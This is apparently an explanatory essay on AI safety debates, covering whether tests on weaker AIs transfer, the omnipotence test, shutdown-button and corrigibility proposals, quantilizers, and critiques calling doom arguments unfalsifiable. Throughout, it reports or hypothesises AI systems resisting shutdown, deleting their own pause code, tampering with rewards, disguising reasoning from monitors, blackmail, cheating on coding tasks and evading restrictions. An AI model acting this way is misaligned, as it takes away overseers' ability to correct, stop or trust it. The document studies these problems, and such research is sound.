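
### Does testing on weaker AIs transfer?

Yudkowsky restated his position in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He argues that experiments on weaker AIs may be informative but won't be informative enough, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Any theory of how to survive a dangerous AI has to come from experiments with AIs that could not have killed everyone, and that is itself one of the differences between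 the experiments and the situation the theory has to cover.

Yudkowsky's main example is the *Mars Observer*, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapor leaked past a valve, collected in the lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had built earlier probes and understood the physics, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce those eleven months. He calls this failing "under load". France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War, is another case. In 1940, Germany invaded through the Ardennes forest, which the French army had expected to delay an attack by at least three days.

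Being able to correct a system later doesn't remove the danger, because the means of correction can fail too. Engineers could send new software to the *Viking 1* lander on Mars until 1982, when an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the code that pointed the antenna. Arbital describes an AI equivalent, in which a block of code suspends the AI whenever the code detects a bad thought. This works perfectly throughout development, but then a more advanced version of the AI notices that the code can only get in the way of its goal, and deletes the code.

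These cases show that careful testing can fail, but not how often. *Viking 1* had operated on Mars for six years before the fatal update.

Critics answered that weaker AIs can teach people a great deal. Comments under the essay, which also appear in LessWrong's copy of *Irretrievability*, quote several earlier replies to Yudkowsky. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from ordinary trial and error. Carlsmith pointed out that they can learn from any failure that doesn't end in catastrophe, including an AI's failed attempt to take over. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thought that AIs might try to deceive people before becoming good at it.

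In the 2026 discussion, Marks accepts that there will be critical moments. He writes that each level of capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work with the previous, weaker AIs can reduce that probability substantially. This work includes research on controlling those AIs, using them to do safety research, and making the rest of the world harder to attack. How much it helps depends on how much time is available, how well people use that time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has shown how such work can fail but hasn't engaged with the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

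Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a book that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks why there should be a clean break between the two. If capability grows without a sharp jump, methods that worked on one generation could still be useful for the next. Yudkowsky answers in *Irretrievability* that gradual change can still be too fast, as when German battalions crossed the border one after another and France had no time to rebuild its defenses.

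The exploit model gives some support to Marks and Kraus. Suppose one option in a billion is an exploit, and a developer runs 300 tests at each stage before making the search ten times larger. At a million options per run, the tests have a 26% chance of finding the exploit. At ten million they have a 95% chance, although any single run fails only 1% of the time. The developer would almost certainly discover the flaw before relying on a search of a billion options, which would fail 63% of the time. A developer who jumped straight from 10,000 options to a billion would have had almost no chance of discovering it first.

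This works only if the testers recognize the exploit, survive it and fix its cause, and if each stage adds more options of the same kinds. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because a more capable AI also thinks of new kinds of strategy. Tests are even less informative if the AI can tell when it is being tested. One commenter compares such an AI to a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard. If this variable affected many other calculations and nobody could read the code, a perfect test record would be little evidence that the capsule was safe for astronauts.

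The same commenter thinks very realistic tests would make the critical moment less of a first try, and that monitoring, backup systems and tools that reveal an AI's reasoning would make a failure less likely to be final. But the commenter also expects several critical moments, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. If there were two, with an independent one-in-three risk of disaster at each, the chance of at least one disaster would be 56%. If work on earlier generations reduced the risk at each to one in twenty, the chance would be about 10%. The historical examples don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

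## What does the omnipotence test ask, and which designs pass it?

Because tests on a weak AI may reveal little about a stronger one, Yudkowsky proposes that designers reason about the strongest AI imaginable. Under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, designers should be able to expect that an advanced AI will stay aligned, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely, even if it suddenly learns every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If they expect it to act destructively in that case, they should treat this as a bug and change the design.

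To pass the omnipotence test, an AI only has to *fail safely*, which means that when something unexpected happens, it does no harm and either stops or asks for approval. For example, an AI passes if it notices a strange new ability, saves its state to disk and halts. It doesn't have to use unlimited power well, and it may be impossible to build an AI that could.

Designers carry out the test as a thought experiment. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes a similar exercise for new researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They have to write a simple program that would do something useful, or one that would destroy the world, if it ran on a computer with unlimited computing power. Senior researchers then argue about what the program would really do.

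Such arguments are easiest to settle when the design is defined exactly. AIXI, a mathematical model of a general AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the signal and use it to train the AI. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Everyone could agree that this followed from AIXI's exact definition.

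### Why consider unlimited power?

One reason for the test is that people are bad at guessing what an advanced AI can't do. Safety arguments such as "it will never find out" or "it can't react that fast" depend on such guesses, and Arbital advises designers not to make these guesses "load-bearing premises". In the Claude break-ins, for example, the cybersecurity exercises were safe only as long as the models had no internet access. Everyone involved believed they had none, but a configuration error had given them access.

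Another reason is that a failure in an exotic case can expose a general flaw. Suppose NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment was due for a century, its engineers would conclude that the rocket's software had a major bug, since correct code wouldn't blow up the rocket under any alignment.

In a real case from computer security, companies sent automated email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking that stray replies would do no harm. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this without foreseeing it, by fixing a flaw that looked harmless.

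The argument from exotic cases works best when the same decision rule produces both the exotic and the ordinary behavior. The smile-maximizer, for example, tells jokes and makes molecular faces for the same reason. The argument is less convincing when a system's extreme behavior would come from a part that never otherwise operates.

The third reason is that designers shouldn't run a search for harmful strategies even if they expect it to find nothing. Suppose an AI looks for a way onto the internet, and its designers have disconnected the cable. They are then relying on having thought of every other route. One they might miss, described in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, is for the AI to time its memory accesses so that the hardware emits cellphone signals. Even a failed search wastes computing power on trying to defeat the AI's own designers, which Arbital compares to building a toaster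 with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

This rule is much harder to follow than it sounds, because useful searches include harmful ones. A clever enough AI that looks for any way to fetch coffee will also look for ways to stop people from switching it off before it succeeds.

### Which defense comes first?

The non-adversarial principle is that designers should never put an AI and its operators in conflict. GreaterWrong's *Niceness is the first line of defense* applies this in two steps. Designers first imagine there are no barriers and try to build an AI that wouldn't hurt anyone however much power it had. Then they assume they have failed and add barriers.

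A nuclear power plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but nobody runs the plant expecting the core to melt and the shell to contain it. Similarly, developers might first design an AI not to want unapproved contact with the outside, then put its hardware inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Estimates of what the AI can really do are useful at this second stage, since a barrier only has to hold against realistic abilities. If the AI does try to get out, its designers should look for the assumption that failed, even if the cage holds.

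By this ordering, Anthropic's decision to cut off live web access after Claude's workarounds was a sensible fallback, but on its own it would not change Claude's habit of getting around restrictions.

### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant, whose random-number examples showed how strong search magnifies small errors, calls a design *robust to scaling up* if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to do harm. To check this, designers can ask what would happen if the AI actually maximized whatever it is optimizing. The omnipotence test is the extreme version of this check.

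Garrabrant also asks whether a design stays safe when scaled down. The omnipotence test can't assess this, because a design that is safe with unlimited power may be unsafe with any lesser amount. Suppose an AI predicts what people would approve of and does only that. With perfect knowledge, its predictions are exact, so it passes. A weaker version predicts wrongly, and if it builds predictions on other predictions, the errors may multiply until it pursues something nobody wanted.

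Garrabrant's remaining criterion concerns the relative strength of an AI's parts. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for flaws, a proposer that improves faster than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. Yudkowsky would extend the omnipotence test to this case, so that the AI detects when one part is too far ahead and limits that part or suspends itself. Garrabrant accepts that people may have to build systems that aren't robust in these ways, but wants them to know that they are doing so and not push the systems too far.

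### A happiness maximizer with a list of penalties

The happiness-maximizer scores outcomes by the state of people's brains, minus a penalty for each strategy on a list. In the omnipotence test, every outcome is available at once, so the AI picks the one with the highest score without the rounds of patching in the original story. The penalties matter only if they cover that outcome. The list contains only strategies the programmers have thought of, which probably don't include the best way to put a human brain into an extreme state.

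This design clearly fails the test. The verdict rests only on the claim that some terrible outcome missing from the list of penalties scores higher than every good one, so we don't need to know which outcome would score highest. A designer could fix the AI by defining exactly the happiness people value, but then the penalties would be unnecessary.

### A cauldron with a pass-or-fail goal

The cauldron-filling AI is dangerous even though its goal looks modest. It scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, so it adds extra helpers to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and they flood the workshop.

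In his Google talk *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares explains why such a small gain is enough. The AI has nothing else to spend its resources on, and more effort could always reduce some remaining doubt, such as whether there is a leak or whether "full" means slightly above the brim. A goal that looks like a limited task becomes open-ended once the AI maximizes the probability of achieving it.

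A literally omnipotent AI could choose any outcome directly, so it would choose a full cauldron, and no helper could improve on that certainty. But every outcome with a full cauldron would then score exactly 1, including those where the workshop is flooded or nobody is left alive. The goal doesn't favor the harmless outcomes, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. Arbital counts a lack of assured reliability as a failure, so the design still fails. The flood is easiest to predict for an AI that is very powerful but not quite certain of success, which is another reason to consider intermediate levels of power as well as the extreme.

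Simple repairs don't help much. Yudkowsky considers forbidding the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI can stay within the limit while building a helper, which then builds more helpers, none of them subject to the limit. He also considers an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success instead of looking for the best one. This AI has no reason to prefer or reject the flood. If the part that suggests plans favors those that take up little disk space, and the flood is simpler to describe, the AI will flood the workshop. It might also build a second AI that does maximize, since that would be one acceptable way to fill a cauldron.

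### A pause button and an AI that pauses itself

In Arbital's main example, programmers monitor an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. They assume no gain will happen faster than they can react. Under the omnipotence test, the gain is instantaneous and the AI acts before anyone reaches the button, so the design fails even if the AI has never improved noticeably within a single day.

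Arbital's alternative is an AI that detects new abilities itself and pauses until a programmer approves their use. If it works as described, it passes the test, because unlimited power would be another new ability it wouldn't use without approval.

The verdict on the monitored AI is clear, but the verdict on the AI that pauses itself depends on two conditions. First, the AI must recognize that its situation has changed, which Claude Mythos 5 failed to do when it mistook real systems for simulated ones. Second, the rest of the AI must have no reason to avoid the pause. If its goal is to fetch coffee, pausing delays the coffee, and a more advanced version might delete the code that pauses it.

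### Why a shutdown button is hard to build

An off button has the same problem. Suppose a robot scores 10 for fetching coffee and 0 if someone switches it off first, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected score is 5. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 1% by blocking the button, its expected score is 9.9.

If a designer gave the robot a score of 20 for being switched off, it would press the button itself or frighten somebody into pressing it. A score of exactly 10 makes the robot indifferent to being switched off, which Soares explains is equivalent to making it plan as if nobody would ever press the button. It won't tamper with the button on purpose, but it will approve an update that deletes the button as unused code, or build helpers that ignore it.

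The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of the first two results in 2024. Under six assumptions, an AI that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad accepts the theorem but questions one of these assumptions, that the AI cares only about what happens afterward and never about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cared about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked. It would also treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing could be disastrous.

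This is a good reply for AIs with ordinary knowledge, but part of it fails under the omnipotence test, because an AI that knows every fact learns nothing from a request. The same problem affects the best-known proposal of this kind, the "off-switch game" of 2017. In that model, an AI that wants what a person wants, but isn't sure what that is, accepts shutdown because it learns something about the person's wishes from the request. Once it is certain, it accepts shutdown only if stopping best serves its goal. This does no harm if it has learned the person's values correctly, but if it has learned them wrongly, its certainty leaves it no reason to defer to the person.

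Very large penalties for disobedience don't work either. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. For example, if a plan earns 1 extra point and carries a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying a stop command, only a penalty above a million points rules it out. If the chance is one in a billion, the penalty has to exceed a billion points, and it keeps growing without limit as the chance shrinks. The designer would have to rank obedience above everything else. An AI with that ranking could behave like the cauldron-filler and spend everything it has on making disobedience a little less likely.

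*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader negative result about *corrigible* AIs, which let people correct them or shut them down. No single reward function satisfies all five of the usual criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the AI earns no reward after shutdown, but it can tamper with its rewards, replacing all future ones with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. These environments are designed to make tampering attractive, and many real environments may offer no such action. That objection has less force for the omnipotence test, which makes every action available.

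### Two recent shutdown proposals

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training an AI to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. The AI can prefer a good five-minute plan to a bad one, but it never prefers five minutes of operation to two. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an AI behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it is shut down. It therefore has no reason to give up anything to avoid shutdown.

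Cullen and colleagues tested this on simple AIs that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. They rewarded the AIs for randomly varying how long their games lasted while collecting as many coins as possible in games of each length. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that the trained AIs were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in environments they hadn't seen.

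Thorstad objects that an AI loses value by choosing the length of a game at random. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred, an ordinary AI collects a hundred, while one that chooses at random averages 50.5. The loss grows with the value of the extra time.

Thornley's training method stops an agent from resisting its shutdown button but doesn't change its goal, so it passes the omnipotence test only if the goal is safe or people can press the button in time. An all-powerful smile-maximizer trained this way would still make as many smiles as possible in whatever time it had. If it could choose any outcome directly, two minutes would be enough.

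Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's AI would also plan for cases, however unlikely, in which it kept running after a shutdown command. Hudson's own method first lets the AI refuse any shutdown request without penalty, then scores each plan as if the AI were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request, and a detour that costs 1 point leads past a button that disables such requests. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

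| Plan | Original score | Score under Hudson's method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown, as its designers want. It must also judge each action separately by this score, because planning to collect future scores would give it a reason to protect them. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, provided the goal doesn't include its own preservation and the world responds only to what the AI does. In a test with language models, a prompt based on the method greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

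Hudson notes that the method discourages tampering only if tampering has some downside for the AI. In the example, the AI loses 1 point by taking the detour. An AI that could choose any outcome directly could disable the requests without losing anything, so the two routes would tie and the guarantee would no longer hold. Like Thornley's proposal, the method also keeps the AI's original choice of actions, so an AI with a harmful goal can do damage before any request arrives.

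### Planning restricted to approved strategies

Designers can also try to keep the AI from planning in dangerous areas. In what Arbital calls conservative planning, the AI considers only strategies that closely resemble ones its users have approved. It leaves new options alone until somebody approves them, whereas a list of forbidden strategies gets weaker as options appear that aren't on it. An AI that suddenly gained unlimited power would ignore almost all of its new options because nobody had approved them.

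This design passes if the list describes each allowed strategy narrowly enough. A travel program that may book only direct flights on three named airlines is still limited to those flights after it learns every bus timetable in Europe. But if the list allows "any journey with valid tickets", the program may book the trip with two nights on station benches.

A description can also stay the same while the strategies it covers get worse. Users might approve of an AI telling jokes after hearing some ordinary ones. But an AI that knew exactly how every listener would react might find a joke that made people do whatever it wanted, and this would still fit the description. Users would have to approve both the category and how strongly the AI may optimize within it.

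Leaving the shutdown button off the list raises a further difficulty. Arbital points out that the button exists, so an AI that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to include one in its picture of the world. Nobody knows how to prevent this in general. The design passes the test for simple tasks with a precise list, but it is unclear whether it passes for an AI that has to be creative.

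### A quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, an AI that chooses at random from the better options instead of taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share *q*.

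The method limits risk because a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as people are to take any given action. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If a person doing the job would cause an average of $5 in unintended damage, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would cause at most $500 on average, however capable it was.

In the one-in-a-million model, a maximizer that examined a million options had a 63% chance of taking an exploit and an average result of −61. A quantilizer that examines the same million options and picks from the top 1% chooses among 10,000 options, about one of which is an exploit.

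| Share *q* | Chance of taking an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2.9 |
| 0.001% | 10% | −5.9 |

The risk depends only on *q* and on how rare exploits are in the base distribution, so examining more options doesn't change these figures. A quantilizer is much more robust to added search power than a maximizer, but designers have to choose *q* without knowing how rare the exploits are.

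*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. Human behavior is one possible source, but it isn't always safe to amplify. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a maximizer because people would find that bizarre. But programmers often write optimizers, so it wouldn't be bizarre for an AI that writes software.

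*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee needs a limit on the benefits that the proxy omits. Without one, the average person's actions may look harmless only because large omitted benefits cancel large omitted harms, and the quantilizer may pick the harms without the benefits. Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned its proxy reward for being far to the right. Maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and quantilizers got better true results. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two.

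Most of the outcomes that omnipotence adds have no effect on a quantilizer, because people with ordinary powers would never have produced them and so they have zero probability in the base distribution. The remaining risk is small for one decision but accumulates. If the chance of an exploit is one in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one exploit in 10,000 decisions is 63%. Arbital's definition of the test doesn't set an acceptable probability of disaster, so whether a quantilizer passes is partly a matter of interpretation.

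Making these designs safer also makes them perform worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization because they weaken all of an AI's planning, good and bad.

### A language model trained to have good character

Developers can train a language model to be honest, considerate and cautious, hoping it will act this way in situations they didn't foresee. This fits the advice that niceness should be the first line of defense. If the model really had good values, or even a reliable habit of stopping to ask when something strange happened, it would pass the omnipotence test.

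The omnipotence test's question has no definite answer for a language model. AIXI has an exact definition, so people can work out what it would do with unlimited power. A language model turns input text into output text using billions of learned numbers, and nothing in its design specifies what it would mean for the model to know every fact. Someone could prompt the model to respond as if it were omnipotent, but the answer would show how it responds to that prompt, and it may respond as it would to fiction.

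The outcome then depends on how the training generalizes. Thorstad describes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have done perfectly in training. For each such goal that would lead the AI to shut down in a new situation, they can construct others that would lead it to stay on by swapping the rewards of two states it has never visited. With enough unvisited states, nearly all the possible goals would lead the AI to stay on. By this reasoning, good character in training would be almost no evidence about character under unlimited power.

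Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because models learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. This argument is convincing for new situations that differ from old ones in a few respects. But having unlimited power differs from everything in training in almost every respect, so current models' success with unfamiliar snakes is weak evidence of how a model would behave with such power.

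Developers can at least test whether a model fails safely at its present level of power. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to continue. Each model was tested on 150 tasks or sessions, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any set, at 11.7%, and no model complied every time.

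The reasons they gave resemble the coffee-fetching robot's. Some cited the need to finish the task first, and Kimi K3 treated a warning that its budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Without signatures, Claude Fable 5's rate on the second set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues then hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had obeyed genuine requests much more often, stopped for 26. Models that stop for anyone are easy to sabotage, but making them doubt every request would make them hard to switch off.

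These models had ordinary tools and harmless tasks, so a low rate of refusal doesn't show that they pass. On a strict reading of the omnipotence test, a design fails if we have no assurance that it is safe, so every current language model fails. On a looser reading, we can't tell whether they pass until somebody can describe a model's goals precisely enough to work out what it would do with more power.

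## Is the argument unfalsifiable?

According to the weak-optimizer argument, people should discount a clean record, and the omnipotence test involves an AI far more powerful than any that exists. Critics object that this makes the claimed danger impossible to test. Suppose good behavior never counts as evidence against the danger, because a weak AI would behave well whether or not its design was dangerous, while bad behavior always counts as evidence for it. Then nothing people could observe before a catastrophe would prove the argument wrong. Philosophers call such a claim *unfalsifiable*.

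### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have alien goals and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critics founded an AI company, Mechanize, and they open their essay by noting that opponents think their work will destroy the world. They have an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

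The critics want a theory that also predicts something about systems earlier than superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". This asks for less than their title suggests, since they say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, yet maintained afterward that their theory had always been compatible with this evidence.

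Barnett and colleagues' best example is a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. They think the suggestion that friendly AIs are hiding hostile goals deserves the same treatment.

The example works because people have eaten many office cookies and know they are rarely poisoned. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could get away with a betrayal. The example also involves hidden motives, so it applies more to the treacherous turn than to weak optimizers. A weak optimizer is more like a coworker who is paid per cookie and hasn't yet discovered that sawdust is cheaper than flour.

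Barnett and colleagues also observe that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions use them daily. S.K., who published a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, answers that no present AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying them. This answer is reasonable, but critics complain about answers like it because it doesn't specify how capable an AI would have to be before the absence of plots counted as evidence against the argument.

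Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models. An online appendix to their book lists six cases, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognizably human failings, and are therefore evidence against alien goals. S.K. counters that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals hardly looks human. The weak-optimizer argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a model that cheats on a coding test has exploited a flawed proxy whether or not a human programmer would have done the same. Barnett and colleagues also count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because it has already happened.

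### Earlier complaints

Barnett had raised a similar objection in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), published in May of that year. He wrote that anyone whose model of reality supports such sweeping claims should be able to use it to make new predictions about the time before the disaster, which would let others check the model. In the discussion of *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, the blogger 1a3orn similarly asked people worried about AI for surprising predictions other than that everyone will die.

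An older post, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, made this charge against Bostrom. One defender conceded that *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. The defender wrote that the book was "weakly unfalsifiable" in that sense, but that almost every book about almost everything is too.

### Evidence has to count both ways

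The objection is strongest when it rests on probability. A commenter in the discussion of MIRI's strategy pointed out that, to be consistent, someone who becomes more confident in a theory after an observation must become less confident after the opposite observation. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI's proxy is flawed. In a certain test, a flawed proxy would produce misbehavior 60% of the time, and a sound one 20% of the time. Misbehavior would raise the chance of a flaw to 75%, so a clean test has to lower it, in this case to 33%.

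A failure and a clean test needn't count equally as evidence. If a flawed proxy produces misbehavior in 1% of tests and a sound one in 0.01%, a single failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by 100, while a single clean test reduces them by only about 1%. Tests of weak optimizers are often this lopsided, so someone who gives little weight to each success and a lot to each failure can look biased. Clean tests still add up, though, and 300 in a row would lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 5%.

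A proponent can therefore consistently hold that each clean test is very weak evidence, but not that clean tests are no evidence while failures in the same tests are strong evidence. If the harmful strategy is wholly outside the weak AI's strategy space, neither the AI's clean record nor its misbehavior is evidence about that strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and cheating as support. If such behavior became rarer as models improved, and the models weren't just recognizing the tests, that should reduce their confidence at least somewhat.

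### The demand for a working demonstration

Predictions of disaster have long been a problem in computer security, because people who predict break-ins get credit when one happens, while nobody notices the companies that escape attack. Beginners can also easily invent attacks that sound convincing but fail because of some small detail the defenders had already thought of.

Hackers therefore developed the slogan "POC or GTFO". POC stands for *proof of concept*, a working demonstration of a flaw, and GTFO is a rude way of telling people without one to leave. The writer lc recommends the same attitude toward claims about AI in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*.

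lc illustrates it with a party guest in the 1980s who warns the developer of a network program, fingerd, that the C programming language makes it easy to corrupt memory. The two guess how an attack would work, guess wrong, and agree on a defense against an attack that wouldn't have worked anyway. Years later, most of the internet goes down. In a second version of the story, the developer insists on a demonstration. The guest spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was mistaken, and returns with a real attack. They agree on a defense that blocks it.

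The internet goes down in the second version too, because a cleverer attacker finds a way around that defense. lc still prefers this version, since the discussion at least started from a real attack. But the story also supports the weak-optimizer argument. The defense stopped an attack found with modest effort, but the cleverer attacker found a close variant that worked. The guest was also right about C before anyone could demonstrate the flaw.

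The demand for a demonstration can't be taken literally for future technology. A later commenter on lc's post points out that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggests that people without a demonstration should admit they are unsure. This is a sensible rule. Under it, people could still claim that thresholds exist, because researchers have demonstrated one in the simulated car that stopped merging. They would have to be much more cautious about claiming that there is a threshold that leads to human extinction.

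Critics also have to decide in advance which demonstrations they will accept. One commenter on a January 2026 repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues complained that people dismiss demonstrations of the predicted behavior as artificial or toy cases, although the researchers only set out to show that the behavior was plausible. Someone who rejects every small demonstration as a toy and considers a large one too dangerous to build has made the belief in safety unfalsifiable as well.

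### Are the rival forecasts any better tested?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. On this view, calling X unfalsifiable means that X and its rival Y predict the same things, so Y is just as unfalsifiable.

A commenter in the discussion of the OpenAI wager uses the example of a dog in a burning room. Some people predict that the fire will grow and kill the dog. As the fire grows, they are proved right against everyone who expected it to die down. Others agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will somehow survive, and neither group has made a prediction that separates it from the other.

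The reply is correct about evidence. If believers and skeptics both expect next year's models to behave well, then good behavior next year favors neither side. But the reply doesn't show that the two claims are equally easy to refute in principle. "Some future AI will turn harmful" has the same form as "there is a white raven somewhere". One white raven would refute anyone who denied this, but no number of black ravens would strictly refute the claim itself. Black ravens can still make it less probable if the believer has said roughly where white ravens live or how common they are.

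A tie also leaves each side with the view it started from. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, describes both views. Skeptics expect people to make AI safe through repeated testing and correction, as they did with earlier technologies. Pessimists think that an agent more powerful than all of humanity, with goals that may differ from ours, is dangerous unless somebody proves otherwise. The post gives the skeptics some advantage, because their approach has a track record and alignment of current models seems to be going well. But that advantage is in dispute, because under the weak-optimizer argument the record doesn't extend to much stronger systems.

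Kokotajlo also asked whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. Someone can therefore hold most of the position and still make forecasts that could prove wrong. The complaint is about how people argue for the position and how certain they are.

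### Can people know the end without the steps?

Yudkowsky has answered demands for near-term predictions by claiming that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Commenters discussing MIRI's strategy gave examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but after an hour it will almost certainly have decayed. Someone who can't guess a single move of the chess program Stockfish can still be sure of losing to it.

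Others replied that a good theory of an outcome usually implies something about what happens on the way to it. A climate forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Someone who predicts an asteroid impact should be able to say where in the sky to look for the asteroid.

In the examples that favor Yudkowsky, people already know what drives the system toward its endpoint. Physicists have measured half-lives on many other atoms, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. The smile-maximizer has a known scoring rule, so anyone can work out roughly where it leads without knowing the steps. A language model has no such written rule, so a prediction about its endpoint needs support from predictions about the steps.

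### Predictions with an "if"

The argument yields conditional predictions about the steps. If a system maximizes a proxy and gains access to a harmful strategy that scores higher on it, the system will switch to that strategy. Anyone can test this on a program as simple as the travel search. Pan and colleagues ran a similar test by giving their simulated driver finer control of its car, and the true reward fell.

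Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, argues that MIRI's predictions about systems at today's level are already coming true. He lists deception, hacking and brittle proxies among the problems its researchers had warned about for years. A commenter on the reposted essay by Barnett and colleagues disputes that MIRI deserves the credit. In a 1998 experiment, before MIRI existed, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target but forgot to penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track shuttled back and forth along one straight section.

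These cases reduce the credit MIRI deserves for foresight, but they don't weaken the argument, whose strength doesn't depend on its originality. They also support only part of it. The cyclist and the robot found their exploits without first behaving well, so these cases show that proxies go wrong, but not that the failures appear only once search is strong.

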